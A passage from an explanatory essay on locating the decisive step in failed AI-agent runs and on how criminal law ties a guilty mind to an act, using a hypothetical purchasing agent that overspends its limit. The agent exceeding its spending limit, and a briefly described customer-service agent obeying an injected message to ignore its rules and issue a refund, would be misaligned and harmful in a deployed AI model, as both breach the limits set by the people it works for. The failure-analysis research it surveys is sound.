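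Scores have risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) scored 52.7% on naming the step and 72.3% on naming the agent. Its method uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each step took information from. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing one.

Two-thirds of the logs are from the shorter group, which raises the overall figure. Liao and colleagues report the groups separately, as do Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, and Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*. Their methods named the exact step in these shares of logs:

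| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, depending on the model used | 40–52% | 22–31% |

The differences between methods on the longer logs are too small to show which method is better. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half the logs, so their 34.5% comes from about 29 runs. Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models weren't clearly better at finding the decisive step. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found it in 27.6% of the longer logs, and Kimi K3 in 31.0%.

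### Running it again

All these methods use the log of a single run to estimate what would have happened if a step had been different, without testing that estimate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a finished log isn't enough to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

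Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, offers a method that does rerun the agent. Shah treats a run as a causal model, a chain in which each action is a random draw that depends on what came before. When the run ends, a scoring rule rates the outcome. An engineer can change one part of the chain and let the agent continue from there. She might replace an action, a result, the earlier history or the model itself, or simply redraw an action by resampling. She repeats this many times and counts the failures. For a run that failed:

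effect of step *k* = 1 − *P*(failure when steps before *k* stay the same and step *k* is redrawn)

Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that the tool call, though it issued the refund, only carried out a choice the agent had made one step earlier. If so, resampling the tool call will hardly ever prevent the refund, while resampling the step before it often will.

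But redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. Suppose a run has three steps and only step 2 matters. The agent makes the wrong choice there 30% of the time, and it did so in this run. If the engineer redraws step 2, the run succeeds 70% of the time, so the effect is 0.7. If she redraws step 1, the effect is also 0.7, because the agent then has to make the choice at step 2 again. Redrawing step 3 changes nothing. She therefore can't tell from the size of the effects that step 1 was irrelevant.

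Shah's solution is to take the latest step whose effect is reliably above zero as the point of commitment, here step 2. "Reliably" means that the confidence interval around the effect excludes zero, so the answer can depend on how many reruns the engineer does. In the filter order, all twenty reruns from step 11 went over the spending limit. But if one run in fifty would have stayed within it, twenty reruns would include no successes about two times in three. A thousand reruns would include about twenty successes, and the point of commitment would move to step 11 or later.

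There is still little evidence that the method works. Shah tested it on two invented causal models with known answers, and demonstrated it with mocked tools that have no effect on the outside world. To account for imperfect replay, Shah has the software report how often a replayed action matches the original, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah's paper gives no such figure.

Their own experiment shows why the figure matters. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, the restored copies always agreed with one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run because the saved copy had left out part of the program's state. But the final result never changed, so it is unclear how much such differences would affect Shah's method.

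### The first error and the last chance

Who&When's definition and Shah's rule can give different answers for the same run. Suppose an engineer tests five steps of the filter order in two ways, with twenty reruns each time. In one test she redraws the step, and in the other she corrects it by hand and lets the agent continue. A rerun succeeds if the agent stays within $10,000 or asks for approval. These are invented results:

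| Step | Correction | Successes when redrawn | Successes when corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Retrieve the current supplier list | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 9 | Keep the spending rule in the summary | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 10 | Plan to buy only 400 filters | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 21 | Draft an order for 800 filters | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 22 | Ask for approval before ordering | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

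Step 3 is the decisive step in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because it is the earliest error whose correction usually saves the run. The point of commitment is still step 10, though someone else could have saved the run as late as step 22.

Step 3 matters most to an engineer who wants to prevent the same chain of events, and step 22 matters most to one who wants a last check before money is spent. Step 10 is the best candidate for a decision, because the agent could still easily have done otherwise at that point and almost certainly wouldn't have afterwards. Retrieving an old list may have been the decisive error, but nobody would call it a decision to overspend.

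The results also show a gap in the definition of a decisive error, which treats a correction as either turning failure into success or not. Correcting step 3 worked in 18 of 20 reruns, which most people would accept as decisive, but the definition doesn't settle whether 11 of 20 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that once the error is fixed, the agent's later actions are also correct. This favours early steps, because a real agent might avoid one mistake at step 3 and make another at step 10.

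Naming a decisive step also requires deciding what counts as an error. The plan at step 2 could have included a reminder of the spending limit, which might well have saved the run. Whether step 2 is the decisive step depends on whether leaving out the reminder was a mistake, and rerunning the task cannot establish that.

Some tools assume that one step was decisive. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge, a language model, to identify "the SINGLE critical step" and recommends choosing the earliest when candidates are similar. A judge that follows these instructions will always name one step, even if two steps mattered equally or none was decisive.

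### Two errors that do harm together

Suppose a run fails only if two separate steps both go wrong. Each step goes wrong with probability *q* when the agent resamples it, regardless of what happens at the other step. In the run under investigation, both went wrong.

If the engineer redraws one step and keeps the other, the run fails again with probability *q*, so each step has an effect of 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.3, that is 0.7 each, or 1.4 together. But redrawing both steps would prevent the failure with a probability of only 1 − *q*² = 0.91. The separate effects add up to more than the effect of redrawing both because they count some of the same harm twice.

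Shah's single-step method redraws the later step whenever it redraws the earlier one. The earlier step therefore has an effect of 0.91 and the later one 0.7, even though they contributed equally. The later step would be decisive under the point-of-commitment rule, because it is the last with any effect, but the earlier one would be decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Shah's other method divides the effect between the steps using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let *v* be the probability of failure when the engineer keeps certain steps as they were and redraws the rest:

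*v*(neither kept) = *q*²

*v*(one kept) = *q*

*v*(both kept) = 1

A step's share is how much keeping it raises the probability of failure, averaged over the two orders in which the engineer could fix the steps in place. If she fixes this step before the other, the probability rises from *q*² to *q*. If she fixes it after the other, the probability rises from *q* to 1. So each step's share is:

½[(*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *q*)] = (1 − *q*²)/2

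With *q* = 0.3, each faulty step's share is the average of 0.21 and 0.7, or 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, as they should. Shah simulated a case like this, with a third step that made no difference, and estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for the third.

This is a fair way to divide responsibility between independent errors, but steps in real runs are seldom independent. To calculate shares for the filter order, the engineer would sometimes have to redraw the search at step 3 while keeping the draft at step 21. If the new search found a list without Northgate, the agent would still draft an order to Northgate, a supplier it had never come across. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps, and 22 steps can form more than four million sets. Shah therefore estimates the shares from a random sample of orderings of the steps.

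Shared causes may be common where one agent is supposed to check another's work. *AUDITA* (2026) planted errors in a system of agents that solved mathematics problems. One agent had a duty to check the others' answers, so almost every failure had at least two causes, an agent's mistake and the checker's failure to catch it. The error in assigning responsibility was 0.589 for a language model that read the whole log, 0.408 for a method that tested steps one at a time, and 0.223 for Shapley values. But the test's correct answers included the duty to check, so a judge that named only one agent was certain to score badly.

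### Three experts, one log

People who read the same log often blame different steps. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues gave 289 logs of failed runs to three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI. Each expert reviewed every log alone and marked all the steps they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The disagreement rate between experts reached about 60%.

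In and colleagues argue that most failures have several reasonable explanations, and that language models did badly on Who&When because it accepts only one. In one of their examples, an analyst blames an agent for starting with code instead of a web search, while another thinks either approach was fine. So they had each model analyse each log three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared that ranking with one based on the experts' marks. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31.

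These results show that a single label leaves out a lot of what experts think, but not that failures usually have several decisive steps. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two of them might have agreed on the most important error and differed only on lesser ones. They also worked from logs, without rerunning the agent. If one expert blames step 3 and another blames step 10, they may both be right, or one may be mistaken about what the agent would have done next. Rerunning the agent could help settle that, but not whether the agent should have searched the web first.

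Much of the early failure on Who&When came from the methods, since Deng and colleagues raised the score from about 14% to over 50% on the same logs with the same single labels. The labels probably still limit how high scores can go, because Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

The task is still hard when a run can have several causes. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 runs by telephone-network agents in which a user had complained about a specific mistake, and labelled one or more causes in each. Their method found at least one labelled cause in 47% of runs, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were correct, and it found a little over a third of all the labelled causes.

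### Failures with no decisive step

Suppose an agent may spend $10,000 a month on office supplies, and it makes 40 purchases of $300 each. It ends the month $2,000 over budget. Cancelling any one purchase would still leave it $1,700 over, and getting back within the limit would take seven cancellations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term *diffuse causation* for failures that have no decisive step. They treat this as a separate problem from tracing a failure through a complicated system. Better records would help with tracing, but not with diffuse causation, because there is no decisive step to find.

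A failure can also lack a decisive step when two errors were each enough to cause it, even if an investigator could describe both exactly. If an order is over the spending limit and also goes to a banned supplier, correcting either error alone still leaves an order that breaks the rules.

Some formal definitions allow for such cases. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) collects all the steps whose correction alone would have saved the run and calls the earliest one decisive. If there are none, it names no decisive step. *DCFA* (2026) avoids an empty answer by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That is sensible if one error did much more damage than the rest. For the office supplies, it would produce a 40-way tie or, if the prices differed slightly, single out the most expensive purchase for no good reason. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)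 instead evaluates its method on how well it ranks the candidates when a failure has several causes, which seems better suited to these cases.

Whether a failed run has a decisive step depends on which corrections count. The office-supplies agent would have stopped in time if it had kept a running total from the first purchase, so failing to start one could be called its decisive mistake. Keeping a total is a good suggestion for the engineer, but it changes how the agent behaves for the rest of the month, whereas cancelling a purchase changes one action. If corrections that large count, almost any failed run has a decisive step near its beginning, because a sufficiently careful agent could have avoided the failure from there. An investigator who claims that no step was decisive therefore has to state which corrections she considered.

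### Do longer runs hide the step or lack one?

Most tools are worse at finding the decisive step in long runs. Zhang and colleagues' methods were almost never right on the longest logs. Deng and colleagues' method found the step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Liao and colleagues' accuracy, however, stayed fairly steady across six groups of the longer logs, divided by length. Each group had only 9 to 11 runs, so a single run could change its accuracy by about ten percentage points.

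Some decline in accuracy is inevitable, because a random guess is right one time in ten in a run of ten steps and one time in a hundred in a run of a hundred. The 17.2% accuracy on long runs is still far better than chance, so the labelled steps in those runs must differ from the other steps in ways that a tool can sometimes detect.

Long runs also contain more steps that show the effects of an early error, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call "downstream contamination". In one of the Who&When logs, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look much worse than the original click, so a tool that rates each step separately will tend to flag one of them instead. The method Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues propose rates every step using a language model's activations, then shifts some of the suspicion from later steps to the earlier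 ones they drew on.

Tools find the decisive error in a run far more often when researchers have planted it. Deng and colleagues also tested their method on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a set in which each run contains a single planted error. It found the labelled step in 80.3% of them, compared with 52.7% on Who&When. A much simpler method, which shows a model the whole log and asks for the step, rose from 17.9% on Who&When to 69.7% on Who&When Pro with the same model. This suggests that much of the difficulty of diagnosing ordinary failures comes from the failures themselves, perhaps because they contain several errors. However, the runs with planted errors were generally shorter, and planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, which could also explain some of the difference.

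A low score therefore can't establish that a failure had no decisive step. The direct test is to correct each suspicious step in turn, rerun the agent many times after each correction, and see which corrections help. If only one does, the failure has a decisive step that other methods may have missed. If several do, as in the filter order, the investigator needs a reason to prefer one. If none does, she should correct steps in pairs or larger groups before concluding that the cause was diffuse. Hardly anyone has run such tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

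Even an imperfect diagnosis can be useful. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise the written instructions that agents followed for spreadsheet tasks, and the agents' success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the revisions used an existing method's diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis does little harm there, because the next round of tests will show whether the new instructions work, but it does more harm in an incident report that assigns blame.

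*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating a diagnosis as a structured claim that another reviewer can challenge, and warns that counterfactual reasoning can test the claim but not prove it. For the filter order, the claim could be that step 3 contained the earliest error whose correction usually kept the order within the rules, and that redrawing the agent's choices stopped helping after step 10. Another engineer could check both parts by running the agent again, if the supplier's prices and the company's files had not changed. If Northgate had cut its price to $8 since then, an order for 1,200 filters would come to $9,600, and the rerun would succeed because of the lower price rather than anything the agent did.

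## When must a guilty mind exist for an act to be a crime?

A criminal court has less freedom in assigning blame than an engineer, who can blame step 3 of a run for one purpose and step 10 for another. For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove forbidden conduct, the *actus reus*, and a guilty state of mind, the *mens rea*, such as intending someone's death. It must also prove *concurrence*, meaning that the guilty mind and the conduct were connected in the right way. Lawyers often explain this as a rule about time, requiring the accused to have had the guilty mind when she did the act.

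Judges have convicted many defendants whose guilty thoughts and harmful acts came minutes or hours apart, even though the rule as stated seems to require a decision point.

### Too early or too late

*§ 15.02 Temporal Concurrence*, a section of an American legal treatise, describes a woman who plans to kill a man, but abandons the plan and becomes his friend. Later, on a hunting trip, she kills him purely by accident. She is not guilty of homicide, because she no longer intended to kill him by the time of the accident. Someone who kills by accident and is glad about it afterwards is not guilty of murder either.

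The order matters for burglary too, which the treatise defines as breaking into a home at night with intent to commit a serious crime inside. A woman who breaks in to escape the cold and only then decides to steal is not a burglar under that definition.

Chan (2000) explains in *The Requirement of Concurrence of Actus Reus and Mens Rea in Homicide* that without the concurrence requirement, courts could punish people for their thoughts. Suppose a man means to hurt someone but accidentally knocks that person over before he tries. Convicting him of causing hurt would punish him for having a bad character.

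The guilty mind must accompany the act, but it need not last until the harm occurs. If a woman shoots a man and he dies three months later, she is guilty of murder even if by then she wants him to live. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *R v Jakeman* (1983). Jakeman checked in two suitcases of cannabis in Ghana for a journey to London through Rome. Her flight to Rome landed in Paris instead, and she left the suitcases there because, she said, she wanted nothing more to do with them. French officials saw the London labels and sent the suitcases on to London. The court upheld her conviction over the drugs' importation because she had a guilty mind when she checked them in, and that act brought them to London.

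### A foot and a mattress

In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a policeman was showing Fagan where to park when Fagan stopped his car with a wheel on the policeman's foot, possibly by accident. The policeman told him to move, but Fagan swore at him and took his time reversing. Fagan's lawyers argued that he had committed no assault, because the car was already on the foot when he formed a guilty mind and he did nothing after that.

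Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that driving onto the foot and staying there was one continuing act, which became a crime once Fagan knew about the foot and chose to leave the wheel on it. The third judge couldn't identify any act by Fagan after that point. As Chan puts it, the court stretched the conduct forward to a time when Fagan had a guilty mind.

It is harder to treat an act as continuing when it has clearly finished. In *Regina v Miller* (House of Lords, 1983), a homeless man fell asleep in an empty house with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress on fire, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. He had no guilty mind when he started the fire, and once he knew about it, all he did was leave the room.

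The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock reasoned that a person can commit a crime by failing to deal with "a danger that one has oneself created", if they have the necessary state of mind at the time. The Court of Appeal had also upheld the conviction, but by treating everything from the dropped cigarette onwards as one act, much as in Fagan's case. Diplock thought the two approaches would always give the same result. Sullivan (1993), in *Cause and the Contemporaneity of Actus Reus and Mens Rea*, points to a later case that suggests otherwise, because a duty to put things right may not help the prosecution if the offence explicitly requires an "act".

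Sullivan also thinks that innocently causing something counts for too much here. He imagines a hotel guest who starts a fire by switching on a light. If the guest then does nothing, he may be guilty of a serious crime. English law would not usually punish a stranger who saw the same fire and also did nothing, even though the only difference between them is that the guest switched on the light.

### Killing a supposed corpse

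Fagan and Miller each had a guilty mind at some point during the wrongful conduct, even if that conduct was only a failure to act. In *Meli v The Queen* (1954), usually known as Thabo Meli, such a moment is harder to find. Several men in Basutoland, now Lesotho, planned to kill a man. They took him to a hut, got him drunk and struck him over the head. Believing he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff and made the scene look like an accident. He was only unconscious, and later died of exposure.

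The men argued that they intended to kill him when they hit him but didn't, and that they caused his death when they put him over the cliff but thought he was already dead. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories, upheld their convictions for murder. Lord Reid thought it "impossible to divide up what was really one transaction" in this way, since the men had done everything as part of their plan.

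In *Thabo Meli Revisited*, Arenson uses the case as an example of judges changing the law because they dislike the result of applying it. Chan notes that the men could not have escaped punishment anyway, because they were clearly guilty of attempted murder. Chan also complains that the judges never explained what makes several acts one transaction. If "one transaction" only means that the acts quickly followed each other, the phrase adds little.

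Later courts have differed on when to treat separate acts as one transaction. In a 1999 Singapore case, two attackers cut a woman's neck and threw her into a canal, where she drowned. One of them said he had thought she was dead. The Court of Appeal was willing to treat the acts as one transaction if the attackers had planned to kill her, or had clearly intended to kill her even on the spur of the moment. It left open whether it would do the same if they had only meant to injure her. A few years earlier, Singapore judges had gone further. A man had beaten a woman with a stick, pushed her under a kitchen ledge and covered her with canvas. The pathologist couldn't rule out suffocation, and the murder conviction rested on an intention to injure, not to kill. The judges still treated the beating and the hiding as one transaction and upheld the conviction.

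An Indian court had taken a much stricter view in 1919. A man knocked his wife unconscious, thought he had killed her and hanged her from a beam to disguise what he had done. The hanging killed her, but the court convicted him of neither murder nor the lesser form of homicide.

Grouping acts together also can't help prosecutors when the first act was innocent. In State v. Rose, an American case described in *§ 15.04 Special Problem*, a driver hit a pedestrian through no fault of his own and then negligently drove on with the man caught under the car. Medical experts couldn't tell whether the impact or the dragging had killed him. An appeal court overturned the homicide conviction because the victim might have died before the driver did anything wrong.

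Many scholars would prefer to rely on causation. On this approach, the men in Thabo Meli committed murder in the hut. They struck their victim intending to kill him, and he died because the injuries left him unable to walk away from the cold. The intention and the fatal act therefore happened together, and what the men did at the cliff was only part of how the death came about. But Chan cites an objection by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. Several armed men could probably have thrown their victim off the cliff without knocking him out first, so it may be unrealistic to say that the blow made the difference.

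The English Court of Appeal combined both ideas in *R v Le Brun* (1991). A man hit his wife during an argument in the street and knocked her unconscious. As he tried to move her, he dropped her, and her head struck the pavement, causing the injury that killed her. The court upheld his conviction for manslaughter because he was either taking her home, where she had refused to go, or hiding what he had done. The judges said that an attempt to help her would have broken the link between the blow and her death.

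The timing is identical in both versions, so something else must explain the difference. Sullivan suggests that a later act inherits the guilt of an earlier one only if the two are morally alike, for instance if both show the same indifference to the victim. Chan agrees, and adds a variation on the Singapore case. Suppose the attackers regret what they did and drive the woman towards hospital, even though they believe she is dead. On the way they crash into the canal, and she drowns. The rule about clear intentions would make them murderers, because they meant to kill her when they cut her neck. Few people would think they deserved that verdict. Sullivan's test avoids it, but judges would still have to decide how alike the two acts must be.

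### How quickly can someone premeditate?

American courts have had a related argument about how long a guilty mind must exist before the act. In many states, an intentional killing is first-degree murder if the killer premeditated it and second-degree murder if she didn't.

In Commonwealth v. Carroll (1963), a man shot his wife in bed after a long quarrel, using a pistol within reach on the windowsill. The defence argued that he had acted on impulse. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a first-degree conviction and repeated an old saying that "no time is too short" for a wicked man to form a plan of murder.

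West Virginia's highest court took the opposite view in State v. Guthrie (1995). A restaurant dishwasher fatally stabbed a colleague who had been teasing him and had flicked him on the nose with a towel. The trial judge had told the jury, in effect, that an intention lasting an instant was enough for premeditation. The higher court ordered a new trial because such an instruction removes the difference between premeditating a killing and merely intending it. It required some evidence that the killer had considered and weighed the decision, which takes at least a little time.

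Arizona's statute on premeditation required the intention to come before the killing by long enough "to permit reflection", but explicitly did not require proof of actual reflection. In State v. Thompson (2003), the state's supreme court held that this definition would be too vague to separate first-degree from second-degree murder if the passage of time alone were enough. It therefore read the statute as requiring actual reflection, which prosecutors could prove with circumstantial evidence. The court upheld Thompson's conviction. An emergency call had recorded four shots over nearly 27 seconds, and other evidence suggested that he had planned the killing.

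The Arizona court's reading makes better sense of the word. Time gives a person an opportunity to reflect, but she might spend ten minutes in a blind rage or weigh up a killing in ten seconds. On this reading, the most serious form of murder depends on a process before the final decision as well as on the killer's state of mind when she acted. However short that process is, she must still intend the death when she kills.

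### How far back may a court look?

Sometimes the only fault occurs well before the harm. A driver who falls asleep and kills a pedestrian isn't acting voluntarily at that moment, but she can be guilty of homicide if she had felt extremely sleepy and kept driving. Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, cites this standard example to show how easily a prosecutor can find a voluntary act. If the driver knew the risk when she chose to keep driving, the guilty mind and the conduct were both present then.

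*Tracing* goes further by holding a person responsible for a later act, done without the usual guilty mind, because she was at fault for getting into that condition. Drunkenness is the clearest case. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, treats a drunk person as aware of a risk if she would have noticed it sober. When she had her first drink, she may have had no idea that she would later drive, let alone hit anyone. Unlike the sleepy driver, she may never have combined knowledge and conduct at one moment. The law accepts her fault in getting drunk as a substitute for the awareness she lacked later.

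The legal philosopher Michael Moore contrasts tracing with concurrence in a recent essay. He writes that courts often take concurrence to mean just that the guilty mind and the act occur at the same time, and that they assume this follows ordinary morality. Tracing casts doubt on that assumption, because most people blame a drunk driver for what she failed to notice.

If judges may look back to an earlier time, they must decide how far back to go. Kelman (1981), in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law*, argues that they have no principled way to decide, and that the choice of time frame often determines the result before any legal reasoning begins. His main evidence is two American cases. In People v. Decina (1956), a man with epilepsy had a seizure at the wheel and killed several people. The court looked back to his decision to drive despite knowing the danger, and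 held that he could be guilty. In Martin v. State (1944), police took a drunk man from his home onto a public highway, where he swore loudly. A court overturned his conviction for being drunk in public because he hadn't gone there voluntarily.

Kelman points out that Martin may also have done something earlier that led to the outcome. If he was beating his wife at home, for example, he could have expected the police to arrest him. Such an arrest is surely more likely than a seizure on any given drive. Yet the judges looked only at the moment he arrived on the highway.

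A dispute about drug addiction shows how the time frame can widen more than once. In a 1973 case, a judge argued that courts shouldn't punish an addict for possessing drugs, because by then he had no choice. Kelman replies that the addict may have had a choice when he first took them. But someone could look further back, to the poverty or other pressures that led to that first use, and the choice would disappear again. Kelman suspects that the judge was really moved by this wider view but kept to the narrow one because it looked less political.

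He also describes a separate choice about whether to treat a series of events as one incident or several. Suppose a woman carelessly concludes that she must kill a man to save herself, and then deliberately kills him. Whether she killed carelessly or intentionally depends on whether a court treats her belief and the killing as one incident. Lord Reid made this kind of choice when he called a series of events "one transaction".

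Moore rejected this argument in a 1993 book, which *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime* (Katz, 1994) quotes at length. On Moore's view, courts search all of history, rather than a chosen time frame, for any moment at which the defendant acted voluntarily, had the required state of mind and thereby caused the harm closely enough for the law's purposes. Decina had such a moment when he started driving. Martin didn't, because the police broke the causal link between his drinking and his appearance on the highway when they deliberately took him outside.

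This is a good answer for Decina. But for Martin, it seems to move Kelman's problem instead of solving it, since a court still has to judge whether an arrest that Martin could have foreseen breaks the link between his conduct and the result. An American textbook that Chan quotes calls the boundary between near and remote causes "a flexible line", which judges draw based partly on fairness and convenience.

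Katz accepts that Moore's picture is plausible but denies that one such moment is enough for guilt. In an example he borrows, a woman in a cinema queue sees a gunman about to shoot her and knows that the bullet can kill only one person. She leaps aside, and the woman behind her dies. She jumped voluntarily, knowing what would follow, and her jump helped cause the death, but hardly anyone would call it homicide. In another of his examples, a surgeon stays slightly drunk whenever he is off duty, hoping that an emergency will one day force him to operate in that state. When one does, his hands shake and he injures the patient. Katz thinks the surgeon has committed no crime, even though he wanted this all along. That is more debatable, and a court that considered why he stayed drunk might well disagree.

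### What has to connect the mind to the act?

These disputes suggest that timing is a substitute for some other connection between the guilty mind and the forbidden conduct. In *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, Sugarman (2026) finds conflicting accounts of that connection in judgments and legal scholarship. *Contemporaneity* theory requires the guilty mind to overlap in time with the conduct, while *actuation* theory requires it to cause the conduct in a particular way. *Normative* theory requires some moral fact to hold, for example that the conduct is wrong because of what the defendant had in mind.

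Intending to kill someone at the moment you kill them is not enough for murder. Suppose a man is driving carefully to his uncle's house to kill him, and on the way he hits a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He intends to kill his uncle when he hits him, but the death is an accident, not murder. The actuation theorist can explain why, because although the intention led the man to get into the car, it didn't guide the car into his uncle, and so it didn't produce the collision in the right way.

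Sugarman argues that each theory is wrong to treat its own condition as necessary. Thabo Meli is a problem for contemporaneity if the court was right to convict. Actuation has trouble with crimes of knowledge. Suppose a factory owner pours waste into a river to save money, knowing that it will kill the fish. She doesn't want to kill them, and she would have poured it in even if the river had no fish. Her knowledge didn't move her to act, but it would be strange to acquit her of knowingly killing the fish. The normative theory faces the problem that some conduct seems wrong whatever the person has in mind, so wrongness can't always come from a guilty state of mind.

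Although actuation isn't necessary, Sugarman holds that it is sufficient. On her account, the purpose of requiring a connection is to make a person morally culpable for their conduct because of their state of mind, and an intention that causes an act in the right way does this. She therefore proposes to start from actuation and look for similar relations that also make a person culpable in this way. The proposal would easily explain Jakeman's conviction, since her intention to smuggle drugs led her to check in the suitcases. The harder cases remain open until someone specifies the other relations.

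Sarch's *Knowledge, Recklessness and the Connection Requirement Between Actus Reus and Mens Rea* (2015) addresses the problem that the factory owner illustrates. The legal scholar Ken Simons had proposed a test for knowledge and recklessness based on what would have happened if things had been different. Sarch argues that tests of this kind face serious problems and that courts should ask openly normative questions instead. This approach is attractive in the factory owner's case, because if a court asked whether she would have stopped had she not known about the fish, the answer would be no, and her indifference would become a defence.

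In his later article, Sarch explains why a guilty mind that a person never acts on shouldn't count. He describes Ted, who wants to bomb a mosque and refrains only because a government agent pays him $10,000. Ted then paints his fence, still full of hatred. His character is terrible and the act is voluntary, but it doesn't express his hatred. If Ted can't get explosives and sprays racist slurs on a public building instead, he is guilty of that, but not of the bombing he would have preferred. For Sarch, culpability depends on how much disregard for other people's protected interests an action *manifests*, and causation is only part of manifesting it. This is compatible with Sugarman's claim about actuation, which concerns whether a state of mind connects to an act at all. Sarch also considers how much blame the act then deserves.

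### If the filter order were a crime

Suppose it were a crime to place an order for a company while knowing that the order exceeded the company's spending limit. Suppose also that an AI purchasing agent could know and intend things as a person does.

In the original run, the agent would be innocent whichever step counts as its decision. While it still had the spending rule in its context, it planned to buy 400 filters, which broke no rule. The spending rule was no longer in its context when it revised the plan at step 10, drafted the order at step 21 and placed it at step 22. The agent resembles the woman on the hunting trip, except that she had once meant to do harm.

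The agent would be guilty if a colleague's message had restored the rule at step 15 and the agent had read it and ordered anyway. An engineer might show by resampling that the order had been almost certain since step 11, but that would be no defence. A person who knows what she is doing acts with a guilty mind even if she never seriously considered stopping.

Suppose the agent reads the rule only after placing the order, while Northgate would still let it cancel. A court could hardly treat the order as a continuing act, as it might a wheel resting on a foot. Miller's case fits better, because the agent has innocently created a problem and can still fix it. But the statute forbids *placing* an order, and if that wording explicitly requires an act, failing to cancel may not be enough.

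The rule in Thabo Meli would matter if the guilty mind came early. Suppose that at step 8 the agent knowingly planned an order over the limit, and the summary at step 9 kept the plan but dropped the rule. The agent then carried out the plan without knowing that it broke the rule. A prosecutor could call the whole run one transaction. But the men in Basutoland attacked their victim while they intended to kill him, whereas the agent had only written a plan when it lost the rule. If a court counted writing the plan as the start of the crime, it would come close to punishing a thought. The case would be much stronger if, at step 8, the agent had scheduled the order to go out automatically. Like Jakeman with her suitcases, it would have finished its part with full knowledge, and losing the rule afterwards would make no difference.

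Tracing would require an earlier fault that led to the agent's ignorance. At step 8, it might have known that its context was nearly full and that summaries often lose rules, but not saved this one. That would be careless or even reckless. But courts that trace a drunk defendant's fault back to the first drink generally use it to establish recklessness, not knowledge, so tracing wouldn't satisfy this statute.

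If the statute also required premeditation, a court following Guthrie or Thompson would need to find that the agent had reflected on breaking a rule. In the original run, the agent spent ten steps comparing discounts and delivery dates to decide which filters to buy, but none of that reasoning concerned the limit. Those steps therefore wouldn't show premeditation, even though they might look like strong evidence of it.

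Spreading a choice over many steps therefore doesn't rule out guilt. A court can join the parts of a plan, treat an act as continuing until the guilty mind forms, or rely on an earlier fault, but each method still requires a culpable state of mind at some point. The agent that made 40 purchases of $300 each had a monthly limit of $10,000. It would still have overspent without any one of them, but the 34th took the total from $9,900 to $10,200. If the agent was keeping count, it committed its first offence then, and another with each later purchase. If it never kept count and had no reason to suspect a problem, it committed no offence, however the court grouped the purchases.

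## Whose decision is it, and from when, if a program or a company acts?

Nobody could prosecute the purchasing agent, because AI agents aren't legal persons. If the law requires that someone knew about the order or intended it, a court has to find that knowledge or intention in a human or a company. Courts have already done something similar with simpler programs, in disputes about a cryptocurrency trade, a tax bill and a loan. None of these was a criminal case, but each depended on who had known or decided something, and when in an automated process.

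### A price written months earlier

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to work out what a company knew about trades its software had made overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers, so the program stopped placing them. Over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers. The exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

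The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, used software that normally calculated a price from other traders' offers. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers to use. B2C2 sold some 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, or about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail if one side was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knew of the mistake, or in some cases if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

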